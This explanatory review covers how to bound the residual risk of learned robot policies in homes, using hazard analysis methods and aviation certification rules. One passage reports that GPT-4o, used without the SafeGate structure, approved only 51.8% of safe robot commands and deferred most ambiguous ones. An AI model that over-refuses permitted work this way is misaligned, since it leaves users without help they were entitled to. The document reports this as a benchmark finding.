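# Bounding the residual risk of learned robot policies in open environments

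## Residual risk and what it means to bound it

A learned robot policy is a robot controller that learns from data how to map sensor readings to actions, instead of following hand-written rules. Robots once worked mainly on assembly lines but are now moving into homes, offices and shops (Agia, 2026, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*), where they will meet situations that nobody listed in advance. Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains after designers and users have taken all their protective measures. Bounding it means giving an upper limit on how often harm will still occur, with reasons for believing the limit.

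Aviation and the process industries (such as refineries and chemical plants) have worked on such limits for decades, because their worst accidents are rare and can come from causes that analysts missed. They developed their methods for machines whose intended behaviour an engineer could write down. An engineer cannot do this for a learned policy, because its behaviour comes from training.

### How a robot learns a policy

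In imitation learning, people show the robot what to do, often by steering it remotely, and a neural network learns to reproduce their actions. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write the resulting policy as a probability distribution π(aₜ | o, l), the chance of action a at time t given the observations o so far and an instruction l such as "pick up the red block". The usual training method, behaviour cloning, adjusts the network to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible by minimising the sum of −log π(aₜ | o, l) over all the demonstrations. That sum measures how closely the policy matches the demonstrators' actions and does not account for harm.

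In reinforcement learning, a robot, often a simulated one, learns by trial and error. It tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and an algorithm changes the policy to raise the expected total score. The designer writes the reward function, but it only scores outcomes and doesn't specify what the robot should do in each situation. Training can adjust the policy only for situations the robot encounters in the process.

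Vision-language-action models (VLAs) combine an image encoder, a language model and a decoder that produces motor commands. Developers first train the parts on images and text from the internet, then fine-tune the whole model on robot demonstrations, mostly by behaviour cloning. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection, holds about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot. According to *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), these models are structurally limited because the policy contains no representation of what its action will bring about and no mechanism for declining to act. Agia adds that the models remain highly sensitive to an object's shape and position, to lighting and to the wording of an instruction, and that designers may be unable to anticipate the resulting failures.

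### Why there is no full specification to check against

Conventional safety engineering starts from a specification, which states what a component must do for a whole class of inputs, possibly an infinite one. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, examined ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, and found that it presupposes complete safety requirements, so that engineers can verify each design step against the one before. They give pedestrian detection as an example where this fails, because nobody can write rules that pick out all pedestrians and nothing else, which is why engineers use machine learning for the task. It is just as hard to specify what a household robot should recognize as "a person who is about to stand up" or "something a toddler could choke on".

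Training data cannot replace the missing specification. A training set is finite and may not represent the inputs the robot will meet. Even if it does, it may barely include dangerous cases, because they are rarer. Training cannot count as verification either, since a trained model fits its own training set largely by design. Salay and Czarnecki estimate that without a specification, only about half of the standard's recommended verification and testing methods still apply (weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each), even if humans can interpret the model. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) acknowledges that data may sometimes be the only way to specify the intended function. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) identifies rare events, which include safety incidents, as the weak point of that approach.

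*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proposes specifying the whole system around the learned component, but not the component itself. For example, "The arm never presses on a person with more than a set force" doesn't mention a neural network, and an engineer can write, test and enforce it. This seems right, but a list of such properties is only as complete as its author's list of harms. A robot that stays within the force limit can still leave a gas burner on or set down a bowl of grapes in front of a two-year-old. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) finds the information needed for such a list scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and people's unspoken expectations.

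### Hazards, risks and open environments

A hazard is a state of the robot and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a pan of boiling water in the gripper above a seated person. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate the difference with an ocean crossing, where the ocean is the hazard and the risk is great in a rowboat but small in a liner. They argue that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes, but never zero.

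Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and part of it is outside the designer's control. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user's. In a factory, the user's measures include training, set procedures and protective equipment. ISO/IEC warn that a home may have none of these.

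The operating domain is the set of stated conditions under which a robot is meant to work. The idea comes from automated driving, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending it to AI systems in general. For a household robot, it might be "indoors, one floor, lit rooms, objects under three kilograms". This limits where the robot works but doesn't list what it will find there. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) explains why, using a road intersection as an example. A coarse description names the lanes, signs, traffic lights and road users. But the software works on camera images, so a full description of its inputs would also have to cover the light, the weather, and the colour and texture of everything in view, and nobody can complete such a description. A home or a street is therefore an open environment,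 a place whose possible situations cannot be listed in advance. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) infers that developers must keep monitoring such systems in the field, because no design team can foresee every situation.

Most of the unlisted situations are individually very unlikely, but there are so many kinds that together they may be common enough to matter. This is known as the long tail. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, treat it as a critical bottleneck in reaching human-level safety in driverless cars. Koopman (2018), in a talk on autonomous vehicles, worked out how it affects testing, using the example of two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles and are each tested for a billion miles.

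| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once per | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds met in a billion miles of testing | all, about 10 times each | about 1% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing every kind met | very many, with luck | 1.01 million |

Both cars run into about a thousand surprises during the test, so their failure counts are similar. In car A the same problems recur, and engineers can fix them. Nearly every surprise car B meets is new, and a billion miles of driving and repair improves it by one per cent. Determining which car a household robot resembles takes data beyond its failure rate.

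Distribution shift is a separate problem, in which the situations a policy meets in use differ from those in which it was trained or tested. Unlike the tail, which would exist even if homes never changed, shift arises because homes change or because the test rooms were unlike them to begin with. Agia notes that even a seemingly imperceptible change in the surroundings may take a policy outside the region where its training data support reliable behaviour.

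### An invented fleet

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company has placed 10,000 robots with arms in private homes, one in each home. Each robot works 2,000 hours a year, about five and a half hours a day, so the fleet works 20 million robot-hours a year. The company's target is at most one serious injury per million robot-hours. A fleet that only just met this target would still cause an average of 20 serious injuries a year, or one for every 500 households.

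In aviation, the familiar figure for a catastrophic failure condition, one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people on board, is one in a billion flight hours. That is a thousand times stricter than the fleet's target, and at that rate the fleet would cause one serious injury in 50 years. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the outcome in aviation is far worse and the aviation figure applies to each failure condition separately. The fleet's target is more demanding in scope, since it covers injuries from all causes together, including causes that nobody has thought of.

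### Chance and ignorance

Suppose the fleet's true rate were exactly one serious injury per million hours. The yearly count would still not be 20 every year. If injuries struck independently of one another, it would lie between 12 and 29 in about 95 years out of 100. That scatter is chance variation, and no amount of study removes it. (All 10,000 robots run the same policy, so a single bad update could affect many homes at once, and a real count would swing more widely.)

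The company also does not know whether the true rate is one per million hours, or five, or a tenth. This uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so evidence can reduce it. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish "frequency", which is how often something would happen over many repetitions, from "probability", which is how confident someone is, given what they know. They recall a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. Asked whether it was risky to reach in, he would have said of course not, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Similarly, a manufacturer with a clean test record may think its robot is safe only because it does not know about a hazard.

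They combine the two by drawing a probability curve over the possible frequencies. An analyst can then use the curve to make statements like "we are 90% confident that the frequency is no higher than X".

### What "bound" can mean

People use "bound" for claims of very different strength. Suppose that in a small trial a robot hands over a mug 100 times and drops it twice. The observed drop rate of 2% is a point estimate, the best single guess from the data. It doesn't bound the true rate, which could well be higher.

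A confidence bound allows for luck. From the same two drops, a statistician can state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 6.2%, because a robot with a higher rate would drop two mugs or fewer in less than 5% of such trials. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is over many trials, where at least 95 in 100 limits calculated this way lie above the true rate. Kaplan and Garrick's 90% is instead a degree of belief, which requires the analyst to also say what seemed plausible before seeing any data.

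Other limits hold only under assumptions and have no percentage attached. Suppose a separate limiter keeps the robot's hand below 0.25 metres per second. This limit follows from the design, without trials, as long as the limiter works and its sensor reads correctly. But it restricts only speed, and a slow-moving robot can still scald someone with boiling water.

The mug figure also depends on assumptions. The trials must be independent, the policy must not change, and the mugs, hands and kitchens in use must resemble those in the laboratory. If they do not, 6.2% is an upper limit only on the laboratory's drop rate. The confidence level accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for the possibility that an assumption is false, and for a learned policy in an open environment, most of the doubt is about the assumptions. A useful bound is therefore an upper limit on a failure rate,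 stated with its confidence level and its assumptions.

### The modelled part and the remainder

A risk analysis, in Kaplan and Garrick's account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The result is a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a degree of damage. If the scenarios do not overlap, their rates add up. For serious injuries in the fleet,

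λ = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) + λᵤ

where λ₁ to λₙ are the injury rates from the n scenarios on the list and λᵤ is the rate from everything that is not on it. Say the analysts find 0.2 injuries per million hours from pinching, 0.15 from people tripping over the robot and 0.05 from burns. The modelled part is then 0.4, and the target leaves 0.6 for λᵤ, or 12 injuries a year. If the company has no grounds for putting λᵤ below 0.6, it has not shown that it meets the target, however carefully it worked out the 0.4.

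Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accident risks, objected that no finite analysis could cover the infinite list of possible scenarios, so the danger lay in those left out. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this but gave two replies. First, every alternative to building reactors also has unlisted scenarios, so incompleteness alone is not enough reason to reject reactors. Second, analysts can add an "other" category and estimate its frequency with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Any scenario that had already occurred would be on the list, so the evidence is that no unlisted scenario has occurred in all the years of experience so far.

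The first reply applies only partly to robots, because a new robot has no injury record. An elderly man without a robot may climb on a stool to reach a shelf, which can also go wrong in unlisted ways, but people have fallen off stools for so long that injury records show the total harm whether or not anyone modelled its causes. The second reply usefully turns a rhetorical objection into a question about a number, but its evidence is weaker than it sounds. "None so far" always remains true because each new kind of failure stops counting as unlisted as soon as it occurs. With Koopman's car B, the analysts could add a thousand surprises to the list and barely reduce the rate of the remaining "other" surprises. Looking back on the field, Garrick himself named incompleteness as the foremost criticism of quantitative risk analysis.

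Safety rules mostly deal with the modelled part. ISO/IEC defines "safe" as protected from recognised hazards. The European Union's machinery regulation requires manufacturers of machines with self-evolving behaviour to assess the hazards of that evolution which are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale. They must also inform users of residual risks, which in practice can only mean the known ones. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the terminology of industry standards centres on specifically identified hazards and carries over assumptions from machines under human supervision. A manufacturer could meet every such requirement for identified hazards and still have no figure for λᵤ, and without one nobody can bound the harm from a learned robot in a home. The two ways to reduce λᵤ are to find failures and add them to the list of identified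 hazards before they hurt somebody, and to limit the harm a failure can do, whatever its cause.

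## Hazard analysis by expert teams

A new machine has no accident record, so engineers usually look for its hazards by bringing together people who know it to work through what could go wrong. They have developed several procedures for this, and one of the household robot's tasks, carrying a mug of hot tea to a woman in an armchair, shows how they differ.

### Failure modes and fault trees

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists the machine's parts, writes down how each can fail, and traces what that failure would do to the whole machine. The team then usually ranks the failures by severity, likelihood and how easily someone would notice them in time. In the tea example, one entry might be the gripper's force sensor reading too high, which makes the robot grip too weakly, so the mug slips.

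FMEA works well for parts with known ways of failing. The learned policy also gets a row, but the team can write little in it beyond "gives a wrong command", which could lead to anything the arm can do. FMEA can also miss harm that occurs when every part works. Suppose the woman waves the tea away and her hand brushes the mug. The force sensor correctly registers a pull, and the robot lets go, as it learned to do when someone takes a mug from it.

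For a fault tree, the team starts from the harm and works backwards. It joins causes with OR where any one of them is enough and with AND where all must occur together. If the analysts have a probability for each cause, they can calculate the probability of the harm. Take some invented figures. The grip slips, the arm tilts or the woman knocks the mug, each once in 100,000 deliveries, and each time the tea lands on her. A temperature sensor should make the robot wait until the tea is too cool to scald, but it fails to do so one time in 100. The chance of a scald is then

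(1 + 1 + 1)/100,000 × 1/100 = 3 in 10 million deliveries.

That is about one scald a year across 10,000 homes with one delivery a day each, or 0.05 per million robot-hours. This matches the burn figure in the earlier list.

The multiplication is valid only if spills and sensor failures are independent. They may not be, because steam could cloud both the temperature sensor and the camera that guides the grip. If this caused a scald in one delivery in a million, there would be almost four more scalds a year. The tree includes these scalds only if someone on the team thought of steam.

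### HAZOP and its guide words

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) dates from the chemical industry of the 1960s. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, describe it as a qualitative technique in which a team from several disciplines uses guide words to find every deviation from how a system should work. The team divides the process into sections and states what should happen in each. For a robot serving tea, one such statement might be "bring the mug upright to the person and release it once she holds it". The team then applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to the statement, and discusses the causes, consequences and existing safeguards for each deviation.

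| Guide word | Deviation | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| No | The arm stops halfway | She gets up to fetch the mug and falls |
| More | The mug is fuller than usual | Tea slops over the rim when the robot brakes |
| Reverse | The arm pulls back as she takes hold | Tea spills into her lap |
| Early | The gripper opens before her fingers close | The mug drops |
| Other than | The robot gives the mug to a toddler | The child is scalded |

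Guide words prompt the team to consider events it might not have raised otherwise, but they apply only to what is mentioned in the statement of what the system should do. If nobody mentions the dog asleep in front of the armchair, no guide word will lead the team to it. The designers of a refinery already have a statement of what should flow through each pipe, but a team analysing a learned policy has to write its own, and that statement was not used to train the policy.

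### STPA

Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that the assumptions about accident causes behind HAZOP and fault trees are no longer complete, now that computers control so much. Her alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. A controller can cause an accident by giving the wrong command, even if nothing has broken.

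The team first names the losses it wants to prevent, here a scald, and the hazards that lead to them, such as an open mug of hot tea that is above a person and not held securely. It then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. The woman instructs the robot, the policy commands the arm, and cameras and force sensors send data to the policy. The diagram should also include the company that updates the policy.

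Next, the team looks for ways each command could be unsafe. With "release the mug", the robot may fail to release while she is pulling, release when she has no grip, release too early or too late, or stop with the gripper half open. Finally, the team works out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about. The team is likely to discover the case of the hand that waves the tea away at this step, because the policy receives a signal that something is pulling on the mug but none that she has hold of it.

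STPA produces no frequencies. Its results also depend on the diagram, so a team that forgets that a visiting grandchild can give the robot instructions will not analyse those instructions. With a learned policy, the team can tell that an early release would be dangerous, but it cannot tell from the network's parameters when the policy would release early.

### Widening what a team can imagine

All these procedures depend on what the participants can think of. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and find that neither HAZOP nor FMEA guarantees that every hazard is found. In his 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas had independent analysts study the same object in parallel. He traced many of their omissions to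 the search process, which was closer to following rules of thumb than to running an algorithm.

Better prompts can help teams find more hazards. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, ran HAZOPs on two designs for a Danish chemical plant that had several vessels in common. For those vessels, the first analysis found 9 possible disturbances and led to 2 design changes. The second, in which the team also had a printed list of typical causes, found 19 and led to 12. Practice may account for part of the gain, but the team noticed that the list helped most towards the end of a long series of meetings, when imagination and patience were running low.

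The same group also tried a checklist of accident mechanisms drawn from some 2,000 accident reports. Three people went through it in about 20 minutes and found one hazard they had overlooked. Such a checklist lets a team learn from accidents that happened to others, but there are not yet 2,000 accident reports for household robots.

### How many hazards teams find

The Danish project gives unusually detailed figures because its engineers followed the plant from the first drawings until it was running. It was a batch plant that separated methanol from another product. The team identified about 200 significant hazards from the drawings. HAZOP alone found 35% of them. Action error analysis, in which the team goes through the operating procedure and considers doing each step too early, too late, in the wrong direction and so on, raised the total to 99%. The accident checklist and a safety officer's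 inspection found the rest. About 20 more hazards that nobody could have found in the drawings appeared as the plant started up, which reduced the share found from the drawings to about 90%.

HAZOP did so poorly partly because the team met before the operating procedures existed. A batch plant has no single normal state, since a valve that should be open in one step should be closed in the next. Without the procedures, the team could not tell what counted as a deviation. A household robot has no single normal state either, and nobody will ever write its full operating procedure.

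Some of the late discoveries concerned hazards that the team had already dealt with. During start-up, the engineers realised that a single fault in the controller could open the bottom valve of the still and release boiling methanol. They had spotted the general problem months earlier, but had written an ambiguous follow-up note and fixed only part of the problem. They had also added a safeguard to stop filling waste drums at 100 kilograms. It worked the first time, but the scale's pointer then swung past the sensor to 107, so an operator who pressed the button again could have overfilled the drum. Taylor and colleagues concluded that a team should analyse every solution again.

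The 90% figure is an upper limit because it assumes that the group had found every hazard by the time it wrote its report, immediately after start-up. In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) instead started with actual incidents, collecting 51 from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. For each contributing cause, they judged whether HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis or MORT (a checklist-like tree of management failings) would have identified it.

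| Type of cause | Share judged identifiable |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 66% |
| Human actions | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All causes | 55% |

Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the process state were the hardest to foresee. These figures may also be too favourable, because the evaluators knew what had happened, and hindsight makes a cause seem easier to foresee.

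Performance in everyday work could be lower still. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operating companies and found that their HAZOPs differed substantially from the textbook method. *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* (2006) examined method statements, in which builders describe how they will do a job safely, on three British projects. The highest hazard identification level was 89.9% on a nuclear project, 72.8% on a railway project and 66.5% on the third. At most 6.7% of the statements on any project covered every hazard the builders should have known about.

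Such percentages are an unreliable basis for estimating λᵤ, the injury rate from everything not on the list, because the studies counted hazards or causes, and a team that finds nine hazards out of ten may have missed the one that injures the most people. Taylor and colleagues distinguished the share of risk sources that an analysis finds from the share of expected loss. Their percentages measure the share of sources, while λᵤ depends on the share of loss. The studies also come from chemical plants and building sites, where the analysts had decades of experience to draw on. An error in the percentage could change whether the fleet appears to meet its target of one injury per million hours. The fleet's analysts put the modelled part at 0.4. If their list held 55% of the total risk, λᵤ would be 0.33 and the fleet would meet the target, but if it held only 33%, λᵤ would be 0.81 and the fleet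 would miss it.

The Danish group's practical conclusion that no single method is adequate for such a plant has held up well. *Hazard identification* (2022), guidance from the Australian offshore regulator NOPSEMA, likewise tells companies to choose one or more techniques that examine hazards in enough depth. In the tea example, FMEA finds the faulty force sensor, HAZOP finds the overfull mug and STPA finds the misread hand. Running all three takes a few more days of meetings, which is a small effort for a fleet of 10,000 robots.

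### Whether two teams agree

The company could also hire a second team and compare the results. The European project ASSURANCE did this on a larger scale. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage facility, which had both refrigerated and pressurised tanks, according to *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*. The teams worked independently. One aim, according to the project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database, was to explain discrepancies by the teams' approaches, techniques, models and assumptions.

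The teams all analyzed the same plant, but their results diverged widely, so the differences came from the analysts and their methods. Analysts would have more room to disagree about a learned robot policy than about ammonia, which is a familiar chemical.

Differences between teams affect even the part of the risk that the analysts have modelled. If one team calculates 0.4 injuries per million hours for the listed scenarios and another calculates 4, the company cannot rely on the lower figure without explaining the gap. Agreement would be better evidence that the arithmetic is right than that the list of scenarios is complete, because teams with similar training may overlook the same scenarios.

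### Adapting the methods to learned controllers

In ordinary STPA, analysts explain an unsafe command by examining how the controller makes decisions. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) replaces this step with experiments, because analysts cannot read the reasons for a decision from a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Analysts divide the policy's mission into phases and list the unsafe actions possible in each. Then they disturb the simulated surroundings, for instance with wind, fog or sensor noise, and record which unsafe actions occur. They use the findings to revise the reward function and the training conditions. In the tea example, the phases would be grasping, carrying and handing over, and the disturbances might include a heavier mug or a person who leans forward.

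They tried this on a simulated delivery drone that had to fly around a tree, with 20 flights in each condition.

| Wind (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, 90% of flights succeeded. The failures came mainly from swerving too little or too much. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training conditions, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. Twenty flights are too few to support this, because with one failure the true failure rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence, and with none it could still be 14%. In still air, the drone also came closer to the tree than the required 25 centimetres. The group changed the training to include wind and a penalty for flying too close, but left the results for a later paper.

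The experiments located a weakness that would have been hard to find by discussion, and showed roughly where it begins, but someone still had to think of wind as a factor to test. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee finding every loss scenario.

In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) applied the older methods to MammoBot, a robot whose two arms hold patients with little upper-body strength in position during a breast X-ray, when radiation prevents staff from helping. They worked with radiographers, engineers and patient representatives to describe the procedure in eight steps. They then applied SHARD, a relative of HAZOP for computer systems, whose guide words are omission, commission, early, late and value. They used STPA to analyse mistakes by the radiographer or the patient.

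Many of the hazards could occur with every part working. The robot might start moving before it had a valid reading of the patient's posture, or the radiographer might trigger the X-ray before the patient was stable. In response, the designers added a waiting period after each change of posture and made the system block movement and exposure until it had confirmed certain conditions. These changes are useful but rely on a fixed procedure and a trained supervisor who approves each planned movement, neither of which is available to the woman in the armchair.

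Stefanakos and colleagues note that many people regard STPA as covering all the causes that older methods find, and more. Their study cannot test this, because they deliberately used SHARD rather than STPA to analyse technical faults. A fair test would give the same machine to separate teams, some using STPA and some using FMEA, and compare the causes each team listed with the accidents that followed. Such trials are hard to find, so the claim that STPA is superior rests mainly on argument and worked examples.

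Both projects analysed a robot before use, but a household robot will also receive requests that nobody has analysed. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that uses a language model to check each request for hazards. It examines the command by itself, then the surroundings, then the person being served. At each level, it checks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, the last being dangers that the task leaves behind. Fixed rules then authorise the task, reject it or defer it to a human. For the tea, SafeGate should check whether the woman can hold a full mug.

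The group tested the check on a benchmark of 230 synthetic commands, some safe, some unsafe and some too ambiguous to judge. SafeGate authorised 92.8% of the safe commands and none of the 100 unsafe ones. Two earlier systems with prewritten constraints let through 26% and 39% of the unsafe commands. The language model GPT-4o, used without SafeGate's structure, also stopped every unsafe command, but it authorised only 51.8% of the safe ones. SafeGate was weaker on ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask for more information. It deferred 28.3% of them, while GPT-4o by itself deferred 91.3%.

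Zero misses out of 100 is a good result, but the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, and that bound holds only for commands like those in the benchmark. SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a household simulator. The paper reports only qualitative results from trials on a physical robot. SafeGate ran on GPT-4o, so a version using a newer, more capable model might recognise more hazards.

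SafeGate's rules act only on dangers the language model identifies, so a danger it misses triggers no rule. If the model identifies a danger for which the system has no prepared safeguard, SafeGate stops and asks the user to define one, which is a lot to ask of someone making an everyday request. Engineers have been trying to automate hazard identification since the 1970s. Taylor, in *Automated HAZOP revisited*, reviews more than 30 years of this work and reports that it has still not replaced the expensive manual approach.

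None of the three projects could check its list against real accidents. The drone flew only in simulation, MammoBot is a research prototype, and SafeGate's commands were invented.

### Whether to put a number on the hazards

Proponents of STPA often refuse to attach probabilities to the causes they find. Engineers can measure how quickly a motor wears out from thousands of similar motors, but a design flaw in a controller has no such rate, because it is either present or not and takes effect whenever the right circumstances arise. An expert who assigns it "one in 100,000" has little to base the figure on, and once the figure is in a fault tree, it looks as reliable as the motor's. Leveson includes standard probabilistic risk assessment among the tools whose assumptions about causes are no longer complete. On this view, the team should look for the worst case and design it out, without arguing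 about how likely it is.

Some decisions require an estimate of the risk. A planning authority deciding whether to allow houses near an ammonia store needs to know how far away is far enough, which cannot be worked out from a list of unsafe control actions. A report for the Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2009) describes criteria for such decisions based on the risk to an individual and the risk to society. Process engineers also use numbers to decide how many safeguards to install. In layer of protection analysis, for example, they multiply the frequency of a dangerous event by the probability that each safeguard fails. A robot company faces a similar decision because it cannot remove every hazard on its list. If it sells the robot without estimating the remaining risk, it still accepts that risk.

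For a learned policy, the two positions can be reconciled. Even if the policy releases the mug every time a hand brushes it in a certain way, that contact happens irregularly in homes, so the resulting scalds do have a rate. The proponents of STPA are right that experts cannot work out this rate through discussion. Experts can list "releases the mug when a hand brushes it" as a hazard, but someone would have to observe many handovers of hot drinks to find out how often it happens.

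## Certification in aviation and the process industries

Aircraft makers and chemical companies also work from hazard lists that they cannot prove complete, and regulators still have to decide whether an aircraft may fly or a plant may start up. Both industries calculate probabilities for the listed failures. For unlisted failures, they rely mostly on design rules that engineers can follow without predicting what will go wrong.

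### How aviation ties probability to severity

The central requirement for large passenger aircraft is section 25.1309 of the American airworthiness rules, which has a close European counterpart. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular that explains how manufacturers can comply, sorts "failure conditions" by severity. A failure condition is the effect that one or more failures have on the aircraft or on people. For example, a total loss of braking is one failure condition, even if a dozen different faults could cause it. More severe conditions must be less likely.

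| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

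The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. That gave a limit of one in 10 million per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Going hazard by hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, one in a billion per flight hour.

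If the household robot company did the same with its target of one serious injury per million robot-hours, each of 100 hazards could cause one injury per 100 million hours. But if homes contained 1,000 such hazards, all just within their limits, the fleet would injure 200 people a year instead of 20. The limits on individual hazards therefore keep the fleet within its target only if the company has a sound estimate of how many hazards there are.

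The FAA does not treat these figures as goals for the accident rate. It also does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. Because data on component failures are imprecise, a result up to three times the limit can still pass for the two most severe classes.

### Rules that apply at any probability

Under section 25.1309, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Engineers have to assume that any one part will fail during any flight and show that the aircraft survives. They don't need to know why the part failed. A pump might seize because of a worn bearing or a manufacturing fault that nobody has imagined, but in both cases another part of the system has to take over. The rule is therefore one of aviation's best defences against unmodelled failures. The main exception is a failure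 that any knowledgeable, experienced person would dismiss as unrealistic, and the FAA does not allow probability calculations in that judgement.

Under the same rule, a household robot's learned policy would count as a single part. The designer would have to assume that the policy will at some point output the worst command it can, and show that the rest of the robot prevents serious harm. The designer would not need to know how often the policy fails, but few robot arms strong enough to be useful would meet this requirement.

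Another rule covers latent failures, which go undetected when they occur, such as a backup valve sticking shut. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the latest revision of section 25.1309, responded to accidents and incidents to which such failures had contributed. If two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the probability of the hidden failure must now be no more than 1 in 1,000.

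In one of the FAA's worked examples, a part fails 4 times per million hours and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has failed unnoticed can reach 4 in 1,000. A second part fails so rarely that the chance of both failing is one in a billion per flight, but the design still does not comply, because the chance of an unnoticed failure in the first part exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000. Checking that part every 250 hours would meet the limit. The rule stops a manufacturer from relying almost entirely on its estimate of the second part's failure rate, which may be wrong.

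In some cases the FAA does not require a probability calculation. Under a separate rule for wheel brakes, a single failure may at most double the aircraft's stopping distance. Such failures can occur in so many circumstances that the FAA considers their outcome and frequency impossible to determine, so it limits their effect. For emergency lighting and evacuation equipment, it prescribes design features or reliability tests, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate a probability.

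These exceptions may be a better precedent for household robots than the table of probabilities, because conditions vary as much in a home as in an evacuation. A comparable rule could require that no single failure of the tea robot spill more than a mouthful of hot liquid. The company could meet it with a lidded cup, without estimating how often the policy misreads a hand.

### Looking for common causes

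Backup systems help only if they do not fail together. In 1989, an engine fan on a DC-10 airliner burst, and its fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The FAA's definition of a single failure therefore includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent, so losing all three hydraulic systems counts as a single failure unless the manufacturer shows that no plausible event could disable them all.

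SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), known as ARP4761A, is the industry's guide to this work. Manufacturers look for common causes in three ways:

- In zonal safety analysis, engineers go through the aircraft area by area and check whether a fault in one piece of equipment could damage its neighbours.
- In particular risk analysis, they start from an outside event, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or a fire, and trace everything it would affect.
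- In common mode analysis, they take each pair of failures that the calculations treat as independent and look for a shared design, supplier, maintenance procedure or software error.

The FAA notes that these analyses can also reveal failures that nobody would otherwise have foreseen. A particular risk analysis that started from steam would have shown that steam can cloud both the tea robot's temperature sensor and its camera, because tracing what steam touches is easier than guessing which two sensors might fail together.

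### Software levels without failure rates

When a system is too complex to test in all its states, aviation standards control how engineers develop it, an approach called development assurance. SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), or ARP4754B, covers the aircraft and its systems. Engineers first validate the requirements, checking that they are correct and complete, and then verify that the design meets them. For software, ARP4754B refers to DO-178C.

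DO-178C has five levels. Level A applies to software whose failure could be catastrophic, level D to software whose failure would be minor, and level E to software with no effect on safety. A developer must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. Many of them concern tracing each requirement to code and a test, and each piece of code back to a requirement.

At level A, testers must also show that each condition in the program's decisions can change the outcome by itself. This requirement is of little use for a neural network, whose program consists mostly of multiplications and additions rather than decisions. Processing a single camera image can execute nearly every line, so testers could cover the whole program and learn almost nothing about how the robot behaves in a kitchen. Aviation authorities are drafting separate guidance for machine learning.

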